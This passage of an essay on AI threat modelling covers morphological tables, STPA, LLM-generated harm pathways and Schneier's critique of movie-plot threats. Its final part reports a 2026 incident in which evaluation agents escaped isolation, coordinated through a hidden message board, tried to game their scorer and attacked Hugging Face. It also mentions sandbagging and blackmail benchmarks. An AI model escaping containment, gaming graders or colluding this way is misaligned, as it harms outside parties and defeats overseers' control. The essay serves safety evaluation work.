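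The voice check works only during a telephone call, which excludes four of the five channels. It gives access only to a bank account, which excludes four of the five gains, and it compares the caller only with the customer on record, which excludes four of the five people. These twelve judgements remove all but one of the 125 combinations that involve the check. In the remaining one, a criminal telephones a bank, imitates a customer's voice to pass the automated check, and gains control of the account.

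This weakness is well known, but the threat model in the first section doesn't cover it, because in that model the criminal always deceives a person. The proposed test has the same limitation, because human listeners can't show whether a bank's software would accept the clone. The company would need a second test using voice-verification software, ideally with a bank's help.

The same table could have hidden the Arup fraud. A team that trusted staff to recognise a fake colleague would have ruled out the pair "finance employee" and "live video meeting". That judgement removes 25 combinations, including the one in which an imitated executive obtains a payment. Checking pairs saves time because each judgement can rule out many combinations at once, but this also means that one false assumption can create many gaps.

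A safer rule would be to delete only logical contradictions and give every practical impossibility the middle grade and a signpost. More combinations would remain, but the team would also have a written list of its reasons for dismissing pathways. RAND's planners usually have to reconstruct such a list, so it may be as useful as the combinations.

### Uses in AI risk assessment

Murray and colleagues used a table like this to generate the 560 combinations from which they chose their cyberattack scenarios. They took the actors from a five-level RAND scale, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, and the targets from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors. They started from the work of Rodriguez and colleagues for the types of attack. Five actors, 16 sectors and seven types of attack would account for the total.

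Murray and colleagues first set aside most scenarios that lack precedent or look unrealistic. Among the rest, they look for those in which AI gives attackers better skills, lets them attack more often, or makes a previously impossible attack possible. Cyber experts review the choices. Looking for previously impossible attacks should bring in unfamiliar ones, but an unfamiliar attack is likely to have been set aside already for lacking precedent. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by deliberately including a few novel elements.

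They have good reason to select so few, because completing one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. At that pace, a single panel would need more than 46 years to complete all 560.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to review, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence about the estimates, but he was reviewing steps somebody had already written down, so the test can't show whether he would have noticed a missing scenario.

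*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) samples hazards instead of trying to list every combination. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, estimates how likely a chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. In the AI version, assessors draw these hazards from four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands because there is too little history for precise figures.

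To find hazards, assessors take one feature of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also consider harm from what the system does well, from its mistakes, and from mixtures of both. Then they examine features in pairs to find dangers that neither feature would create alone. Ritchey's groups, by contrast, mainly use pairs to rule out combinations.

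Wisakanto and colleagues don't extend this to every group of three or more features, because the number of groups grows too quickly. For larger groups they rely on known threats and on ideas from the assessors. But their example of a dangerous combination has three parts: advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They say that no smaller set of these would allow the same attack planning, so an assessor who checked only pairs could miss it.

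They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right for finding gaps, because a rough description is enough to prompt a test. Murray and colleagues object that the resulting choice of scenarios is systematic but potentially overwhelming, which is a fair concern because they have to put numbers on each scenario.

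*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and The Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) is the closest use of Ritchey's own method. Planners often build future scenarios from two uncertainties with two outcomes each, which gives only four scenarios. Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions, including how quickly AI improves, how intensely countries compete and how well governments regulate it. They report 47 possible conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but the numbers of conditions per dimension that they multiply to get that total add up to 46.

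Ritchey's groups assess each pair by discussing whether the two values can coexist. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, then averaged the ratings to score each pair. This is much quicker than discussing nearly a thousand pairs, but an average of separate ratings can't show that two fairly harmless conditions would be dangerous together, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find dangerous combinations.

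Survey respondents were more uncertain about a scenario with one powerful AI agent, more confident in a world with many agents, and more concerned about misaligned and influence-seeking systems. These views about the future are useful, but the combinations describe states of the world rather than harm pathways, so an evaluator would still have to work out who does what in each one.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six commonly discussed risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and then traces the steps from hazard to harm. Starting from familiar risks makes them easier to compare but leaves unfamiliar combinations unexamined. Even with only two values each, seven dimensions would give 128 combinations, which could be searched for those that none of the six risks occupies.

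### Guide words and control structures

Safety engineers have other ways to make a search systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each part of a design. For a pipe, combining "no" with "flow" prompts the team to ask what happens if the flow stops.

The same words work on a payment procedure that requires an employee to call headquarters before sending money. "No" suggests the employee skips the call. "Late" suggests the employee calls after paying, as happened at Arup. "Other than" suggests the employee calls the wrong number. A team can do this without imagining a criminal, but it needs a written procedure.

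Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead starts from how a system is controlled. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

At the voice-model company, one such action is approving a customer. The company might approve someone who lied about having permission to clone a voice, or it might check customers when they join and never again. The diagram would also show that a reseller's customers reach the voice model without any check. In the pre-mortem example, the company learned about that exemption only because the sales manager happened to mention it.

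Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He suggests using it alongside AI developers' existing tests and emergency procedures, or to check what those cover. This seems sensible because STPA is good at showing how a safeguard could fail, but only if someone has drawn the relevant part of the system, so an analyst who draws only the voice-model company won't discover the bank's voice check.

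### How complete the list is

A table with every combination is complete only for the dimensions and values its makers chose. The team found the voice-check fraud because somebody had listed software among the things a criminal could deceive. If that row had contained only people, the team could have examined every combination without finding this fraud.

Experts described a scenario to Murray and colleagues in which an AI agent attacks autonomous vehicles with worms, and it illustrates the same problem. If the actor, the target and the type of attack are all missing from the original lists, the scenario wasn't among the 560 combinations, so better selection rules couldn't have selected it. Adding the missing value to each list would raise the total to 816, and the scenario would be one of the 256 new combinations.

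As a partial remedy, Ritchey's software makes the group add an option such as "none of the above" when no value in one dimension fits a particular value in another. This can draw attention to a missing value, but only when the existing ones visibly fail to fit. Otherwise the group may leave the option nearly empty, much as the mechanics did with "all other problems".

Practitioners could help supply values. A payment clerk who struggles to think of a new attack may still be able to name another way her company confirms a request, and each answer gives the team another value to combine with the others.

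The team also has to use judgement when choosing which surviving combinations to investigate. If 60 remain and it has time for ten, it will probably choose the ten that seem most realistic, which are likely to resemble known cases. It could instead reserve a few places for combinations drawn at random, or for those that differ from every known pathway in at least two dimensions. Some of that effort would be wasted, but the team would investigate combinations it would not otherwise have picked.

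Chains of events fit the table worst. The Arup fraud used a written message that led to a video meeting, but each combination in the table above has only one channel. Ritchey allows some dimensions to take several values at once, which would record both channels but not their order. Treating the fraud as two successive events with 625 possibilities each would give 390,625 sequences before any checking.

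A chain of events can also make an excluded pair possible. The team would probably rule out "IT help desk" with "a payment", because help-desk staff don't send money. That is correct for a single event, but a criminal who obtains a password from the help desk may be able to use it to reach someone who does send money, or a system that makes payments.

Wisakanto and colleagues handle chains separately. Assessors trace steps forward from a feature of the AI system and backward from a harm, then consider general ways a risk can spread or grow between steps. Applying these to a known pathway produces variants, so this is also a form of listing, but the assessors must still think of the intermediate steps. Mylius expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the analysis, which would make it less work to write out the many combinations and chains that people have no time to examine.

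## Asking language models to propose pathways

A team working through the voice-fraud table by hand has 625 combinations to consider, or 390,625 if it allows two events in a row, and people start skimming long before the end. A language model can attempt every cell several times, because it doesn't tire and each extra draft takes little compute. Its training text also covers payment procedures, telephone systems, court cases and speech research, knowledge that a workshop organiser would have to collect from several experts. In Klein's account, people keep their doubts to themselves to avoid offending colleagues, a reason that doesn't apply to a model.

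Language models can produce far more ideas than experts do. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language processing researchers to write one research idea each, which took them 5.5 hours on average. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. The comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the researchers wrote full proposals and the program's 4,000 ideas were only seeds for proposals, though no panel of experts would write that many seeds.

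A language model can draw only on what people have written down. It could not have accounted for the voice-model company exempting a reseller from identity checks unless someone had supplied that information.

### A pipeline for the voice-fraud table

To search its table this way, the company's team would first give the language model the threat model and the pathway register, which is the dated list of pathways the company already knows. The team would also include facts that no outsider could have read.

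The team then assigns each run one cell, which combines an actor, a target and a channel, instead of asking for "new frauds" in general. The model has to write the pathway as steps, identify where voice cloning helps, and identify the line of the threat model that would have to be wrong. It may also answer that a cell is empty, since a model that must fill every cell will invent something. The team runs each cell several times, ideally with models from different developers.

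The next step is to merge duplicate drafts. Two drafts count as one pathway if they share the actor, the target and the step where AI helps, even if the wording differs. A second model then criticises each remaining pathway, and must identify which step would fail and which entry in the register is closest. Pathways that pass this review go to people like the payment clerk and the fraud investigator.

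Five invented drafts illustrate the result.

| Assigned cell | Draft pathway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee; finance employee; telephone | Someone who used to work in the finance team imitates a manager and asks a former colleague for a payment | Goes to the experts; the threat model lists only outside groups |
| Criminal group; household; telephone | The group imitates a relative who urgently needs money | Merged with an entry in the register |
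| Criminal group; bank's automated voice check; telephone | The group imitates a customer and gains control of the account | Goes to the experts; a test with human listeners can't cover software |
| Criminal group; bank's automated voice check; telephone | The group imitates a customer and obtains the bank's confidential documents | Rejected; the check holds no documents |
| Criminal group; finance employee; live video meeting | The group imitates an executive and obtains a payment | The critic rejects it because staff would notice; the team restores it |

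The fourth draft is nonsense, though it reads as smoothly as the third. The fifth describes the Arup fraud, which a critic trained on text from before 2024 could easily have dismissed for the same reason people did. As with pairs in the table, the critic should reject a draft only if it contains a contradiction, and should send doubts about how people behave to the experts.

### Generators built for other purposes

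*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing system, developed at Apple and Johns Hopkins University to improve a model's behaviour. People supply a document describing how the model should behave, a list of 12 domains, such as medicine and national security, and three "threat models". The paper uses this term for the source of trouble, which can be a malicious user, a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads, or the model itself. The model then writes its own training scenarios for the 36 combinations of domain and threat model.

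Zhang and colleagues' method starts with short contrasts between good and bad conduct that mention no setting, then places each contrast in a domain. A separate call to the same model removes unsuitable or repetitive scenarios. This left 935 scenarios, which the model expanded into 7,137 pairs of training tasks.

Writing the contrast before the setting is worth copying, because otherwise a model may produce the same dilemma in twelve settings. A fraud team could first list the ways a proof of identity can fail, then decide whether each one applies to companies, banks or households. The critic's rule about duplicates suits a gap search less well. It requires dropping any scenario that seems to repeat an earlier one, which does little harm when the aim is training material, but an apparent duplicate may be the scenario that matters in a search for gaps.

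*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) uses a generator to build tests of what AI agents choose to do under pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, and the safe tool keeps returning errors. Combining each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, gives 5,874 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, scored 79% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool. The researchers chose the four domains themselves and took many of the dangerous capabilities from existing catalogues. The generator varies the workplace, the agent's role and the messages the agent receives, so it can't add a fifth domain.

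*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore Armed Forces that used language models to prepare attack paths for a cyber defence exercise. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to write two such paths by hand, and the system reduced the work from months to days. Participants rated its scenarios about as highly as human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The system checks its steps on the real exercise network because its designers did not trust a model to judge its own success, but nobody can check a proposal about a hurried finance employee that way.

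Before building AEGIS, Tung and colleagues tried two existing AI agents and compared their decisions with those of skilled human testers. One agent made an assumption it could have tested and, because of it, dismissed an option that might have worked. Models can evidently create the same kind of gap as the American officers did in 1940.

Two of these three systems fill categories that people chose beforehand, and AEGIS looks for routes to a goal that the organiser sets. None of them was built to find gaps in a threat model. Two older tools are closer to that purpose. AHA! (2023) paired common AI failures with the people they affect, then had crowd workers and language models describe the harm. Farsight (2024) showed people possible harms while they wrote prompts for a new application. Both were meant to make designers think about side effects, but neither starts from a written threat model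 and looks for what is missing.

### Ideas that look better on paper

The most careful comparisons of human and model ideas use research proposals, the nearest stand-in for harm pathways. In a 2024 experiment, 79 experts scored ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human researchers' ideas. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

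Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The program's ideas therefore beat the researchers' ordinary ideas rather than their best, which is still more than most people would have expected in 2024.

Reviewers' overall scores rose with novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to feasibility. A panel that scored harm pathways the same way would favour striking ones over workable ones, much as contest judges may favour a vivid story.

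Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested the quality of the ideas by having 43 researchers carry out 24 of the program's and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent about 100 hours on each, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects blind.

| | Novelty before | Novelty after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
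| Researchers' ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The experiment establishes that experts overrated the program's ideas when they could only read them. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final scores, compared idea by idea, don't differ significantly. Overrating is also a serious risk in threat modelling, where people can usually only read the proposed pathways. Evaluators can't commit a fraud to see whether it works, but they can build a rough test of the most doubtful step before adding the pathway to the threat model.

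Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models, some released in the summer of 2026, with the ideas in papers published that year. The models could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Their proposals covered the ideas in the human papers 18% as well as those papers covered one another's, and making a set of proposals up to 17 times larger did not come close to closing the gap.

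The models often identified the problems researchers were working on but rarely their concrete approaches. A rough description can still prompt a test, but not if it is as broad as "criminals could use cloned voices against banks". Any reasonable register already contains that threat, and a team usually lacks the particular step.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that no researcher shares are opportunities everyone else has missed, which is what people searching for gaps hope to find. They showed proposals to experts who did not know their origin, and the experts rated the unshared ones worst.

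However, experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and nobody carried out these proposals. Several of the models were also lighter, cheaper ones rather than their developers' best, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

### How alike the answers are

Sampling many times helps only if the answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity with software that converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, which suggests that using a second developer's model adds less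 variety than one would hope.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and those score only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after accounting for shared topic and format.

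Their count of ideas is easier to interpret than the similarity scores. They asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The others included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Schaeffer and colleagues fairly point out that people have likened time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers for comparison, we can't say that the models are narrower than people. But if four drafts in five contain the same obvious idea, a team looking for gaps has to read past them whether or not people would have done the same. The rare answers did appear under an ordinary prompt, so repeated sampling is worthwhile.

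Prompting in another language probably won't help. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that the effect is generally pervasive across the 23 models and 13 languages it covers.

Rewording the prompt helps a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to consider what most models would answer and then do something else. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance.

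Assigning the subject seems to work better. Zhong and colleagues scored the variety of each set of proposals from 0 to 100, with higher scores for proposals that share less with their nearest neighbours. In one field, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model they named, scored 35 when it chose freely and 61 when each run received a topic. The human papers scored 84. The model scored 28 when given a map of the field that showed which directions were already crowded. This result comes from one old model in one field, but it supports assigning a cell to each run and gives reason to doubt that showing a model the register is enough to make it avoid known pathways. People still draw up the table that the cells come from, so assigning cells makes the drafts more varied but does not add rows that the table lacks.

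The similarity scores also affect merging. In the 2024 experiment, the program deleted any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one, which left about 200 of every 4,000. If different ideas can score above 0.8, some of the deleted ideas may have been new. It is unclear how many, because the two studies measured similarity with different software. A team can avoid this problem by merging ideas that share an actor, target and step, but this takes more work.

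### Models as critics

The second model in the pipeline is meant to save the experts' time, but the evidence on models as judges is mostly discouraging. In 2024, Si and colleagues tested whether models could tell the ideas that experts had ranked highest from those they had ranked lowest. The best model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was also hard for human reviewers, who predicted each other's judgments only 56.1% of the time.

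Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists, at least for judgements of novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly classified any idea as "not novel", the lowest category. *HindSight* (2026) reports that, among 200 generated ideas, those a model considered more novel were less likely to match later papers. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and good ideas can go unpublished.

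A critic that almost never calls an idea old can't reliably catch proposals that are already in the register. Showing the critic the closest entry and asking which step differs would work better. If it can't name one, the proposal is a duplicate. Sinhahajari and colleagues also found that many generated questions were narrow or tied too closely to the source text, and that judges often missed this unless told to look for it. A model that has just read the threat model may likewise produce small variations on it. The team could withhold the threat model from some runs and compare the proposals.

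Models do better when they check a draft against a written document. When Zhang and colleagues at Apple skipped the step in which their model checks and revises its own scenarios, the trained model's rate of misconduct on one benchmark rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. In that step, the model checked for consistency with a document, which is much easier to judge than novelty.

### Refusals and reading time

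Commercial models refuse some questions about weapons and attacks. These refusals might leave a few cells empty for a team working on fraud, and whole rows empty for a team working on biology. An empty cell looks the same whether the model refused or found nothing, so the pipeline has to record refusals separately.

Safety training can also interfere with legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their model only on safety principles, with none about helpfulness, its score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Asking for the actor, the target and the affected step, but not the method, should reduce refusals, and evaluators rarely need the method to choose a test. A developer could instead use an internal model with fewer restrictions, but would then need to handle its output securely.

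The experts' time is probably the tightest limit. Ten drafts for each of the 625 cells make 6,250 drafts. If 5% survive merging, as in the 2024 experiment, about 310 remain. Reviewers in that experiment spent 32 minutes on each idea, so reading each remaining draft once would take about 165 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for one person. A quick first reading would take much less time, but the experiment on executed ideas shows that a quick reading can easily mislead.

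None of these studies measures how many real gaps a model finds. A developer could measure this using harms that became public after a model's training data ended. Recall would be the share of those harms that the model proposed, and precision would be the share of its proposals that experts accept as plausible and serious. Suppose ten such harms occurred, the model proposed six of them, and experts accepted 30 of its 300 proposals. Recall would be 60% and precision 10%. Both measures are needed because a model could raise its recall just by proposing more harms. The Arup fraud would be a poor test case, because Brundage and colleagues had described a fake video call scenario in 2018 and a model could repeat it.

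### A model that helps to write its own tests

A developer will be tempted to generate scenarios with its own best model, which may be the model it is about to test. In SIGMA, one model writes the scenarios, criticises them, grades the answers and learns from the grades. This can work, as the average rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% on a benchmark from outside the project, in which an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail, leaks or worse.

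But people had already thought of blackmail and written the benchmark. If a model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, it won't propose it as a generator or notice its absence as a critic, so the test results will look fine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that their method amplifies the model's reading of its instructions, including any flaws in the instructions. Worse, a sandbagging model could deliberately leave out the pathways it was able to use.

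Using another developer's model to generate pathways would deal with deliberate omissions by the model under test, but it would do less about unintentional ones, because the outputs of different models overlap so much. It would also reveal the threat model to a competitor, unless the developer running the tests runs the other model on its own computers. The developer should keep any scenario it uses for training out of its tests, since a model will probably pass a scenario it was trained on. People should choose the table's dimensions and set the thresholds, and people who have not seen the model's list should propose some of the pathways.

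## The case against imagining scenarios

A team can use a language model to fill the voice-fraud table with thousands of stories. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who held the contest for implausible terrorist plots, has argued since 2005 that such stories do little to improve security. He was writing about terrorism, but most of his argument applies to any threat model built from imagined attacks.

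### Movie-plot threats

Schneier calls a fear based on a very specific attack scenario a "movie-plot threat". In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), published two months after the London bombings, he objected that defending against a particular plot "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions guarding subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money and may have encouraged them to choose the bus.

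Schneier's *Announcing: Second Annual Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (2007) uses airport security as its main example of attackers switching tactics. In its account, screeners looked for guns and bombs, so the terrorists used box cutters. When screeners confiscated box cutters and small knives, the terrorists hid explosives in their shoes, and when screeners began checking shoes, they turned to liquids.

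Schneier also thinks officials have a bad reason to prefer specific defences. After an attack on a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody protected chemical plants, so officials protect their careers by defending obvious targets. AI developers face a similar temptation, because a test for a famous danger is easier to show to a journalist than better monitoring of internal systems.

Schneier's *Announcing: Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (2006) introduced the first contest, which showed how easily people can produce plots. Schneier asked for unlikely but plausible attacks that 20 to 30 unskilled people could carry out with about $500,000. According to his *Movie Plot Threat Contest: Status Report*, the post had 580 comments before the month ended, and the plots fell into a few broad categories, much as the entries to OpenAI's contest later did.

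In a column quoted by Boing Boing (2009), Schneier attributed the success of the attacks of 11 September 2001 to failures of coordination and local control within the FBI, along with some luck on the attackers' side. He rejected the usual explanation that nobody had imagined such attacks. If he is right, imagining more scenarios would not have helped, because the important information already existed but didn't reach the people who could use it.

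### Why detail convinces people

Psychologists have found another reason to distrust scenarios. Adding a detail can make a story seem more likely, although it can only make the story less likely or leave its probability unchanged. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last factor can't exceed 1, the two together can't be more probable than A alone.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, apparently because the invasion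 supplied a reason for the suspension. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, applies the lesson to futurists who attach many details to their predictions.

The voice-fraud pathway in the first section has five steps. If each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have succeeded (an invented figure), the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may not notice that the whole fraud will probably fail. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A team that relies on scenarios may therefore neglect harms of the second kind.

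This bias affects how people judge a pathway once they have it, so it is a stronger argument against ranking scenarios by how convincing they sound than against writing them. Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the bias. In another of the experiments, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25% made this mistake. When respondents also had to give the number of men over 55 first, 11% did. An evaluator could likewise ask how many of 100 criminal groups attempting the fraud would get past each step, and then how many would get the money.

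### What the sceptics would do instead

Schneier wanted governments to spend more on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which are useful whatever attack terrorists are planning. The nearest equivalent for AI is a general defence, such as isolating a model during tests, monitoring everything it does, or requiring a second person to confirm a large payment. That last rule works against a cloned voice, a forged email or a dishonest colleague without anyone having to predict which will come.

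Incident reporting replaces imagined failures with real ones, including those that caused no harm. In open-ended testing, evaluators give a system a realistic task and study whatever it does, instead of checking whether it can complete a step chosen in advance.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful test of both sides, because people had already been writing threat models and warnings about AI systems for years.

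### The July 2026 incident

In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of several models, the AI agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

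Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had misunderstood the scorer and gained nothing from this effort. They did obtain some private data from Hugging Face.

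The independent account comes from two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' own records but did not examine the company's response or the earlier incidents. OpenAI is the main source on both.

Its account fits Schneier's explanation of 2001 rather well. On 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

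Like Schneier's terrorists, the agents also switched methods when one was blocked. OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed, but the fixes delayed the agents by a few days at most. By 8 July they had found another way to leave messages and another way onto the internet.

General defences might have worked better. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards after the event, so this needs independent confirmation. But *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reaches a compatible conclusion from a wider set of cases. It compares the Hugging Face attack with incidents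 at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and finds that in all of them some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. A developer could have fixed all three without imagining an attack on Hugging Face.

### Which parts people had foreseen

More than three years earlier, researchers had warned about agents leaving a test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) briefly points out that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model actually spreading. In February 2026, IST published a warning scale for loss of control, and incidents that move from a test environment into real systems count towards its second level.

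The 2023 paper also anticipated that testing could harm outsiders. It cited an evaluation of GPT-4 in which testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker hired online, and it recommended safety protocols. But the outsiders it considered were people the testers had brought in, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published two months later, recommended that evaluators use sandboxes, meaning isolated computing environments, where necessary to avoid real-world harm. That advice was sensible, but it assumed the sandbox would contain the model. In RAND's terms, this assumption was load-bearing, and it became more vulnerable as models got better at breaking into computers.

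Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), written the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, argues that several benchmarks and expert assessments had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack, though it concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict. These benchmarks measured what the models could do when told to attack something, so they gave little warning that agents would attack an outside company nobody had mentioned.

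Coordination among supposedly isolated agents was the least clearly foreseen part of the incident. AI safety researchers had long discussed collusion between AI systems in general. METR came closer to foreseeing it earlier in 2026, when it objected that Anthropic had not considered how misaligned behaviour might spread from one copy of a model to others. OpenAI later listed agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. But METR did not describe hundreds of agents with different tasks dividing up work during a test. IST's examples of the behaviour its warning system looks for include deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, but not cooperation between agents. In August, IST was still asking what kind of collaboration had taken place.

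No threat model published before July appears to have combined these parts. IST's title therefore claims too much. IST had foreseen a category of incident, and a broad category is easier to get right than a particular event. Back-testing, which checks a method against many past harms, would also be much more informative than a single incident.

Both sides can use this result. A sceptic can say that people had written down most parts of the attack, some in 2023, and that this did not prevent it. A defender of scenarios can answer that OpenAI's staff interpreted what they saw in early July as an outage and a security hole because they had not imagined agents cooperating across separate tests. A table like Zwicky's, with one dimension for how an agent gets out, one for whom it works with and one for whom it harms, would have contained the combination. It is less certain that anyone would have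 picked it out or acted on it. The late-May observations were much stronger evidence than an imagined scenario, and they did not change the response.

### What scenarios are still needed for

An evaluator can't use general defences or incident reports to decide what to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that a test threshold such as giving an amateur meaningful help with a biological weapon is too vague to use until someone decides which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. Those decisions require at least a rough description of a pathway.

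Schneier's argument about switching targets is also weaker for AI developers than for governments. *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* treats changing targets as effortless for a terrorist, which is close to true for someone carrying a bomb through a city. But a company that refuses to clone voices for unidentified customers obstructs every fraud that needs its voice model, so it doesn't have to guess which firm criminals will rob. Criminals can still go to another company's model, which will be easy if that model is as good and has fewer checks.

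Open-ended testing is a better rival to imagining scenarios, and the July evaluation became an open-ended test by accident. OpenAI had set out to measure how well its models exploit software, but it also learned about cooperation from records of the agents' behaviour. A score on the 898 tasks would not have revealed this. Unfortunately, some of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Evaluators who let a system act freely need better containment than those who test a single step, and to design that containment they have to think about how the system might get out.

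Incident reporting depends on somebody looking for incidents. IST reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Reporting that case promptly could have warned OpenAI before its agents left their first message, but Anthropic had not yet noticed it. Finding an incident's causes takes still more work. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

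For the worst harms, the first incident may also be the catastrophe. The July attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", did fairly little damage, and the two months of smaller signs before it support the sceptics' hope that minor failures come first. That hope is reasonable for AI agents that misbehave often and under observation, but much less so for a person who uses a model once, in private, to prepare a biological attack.

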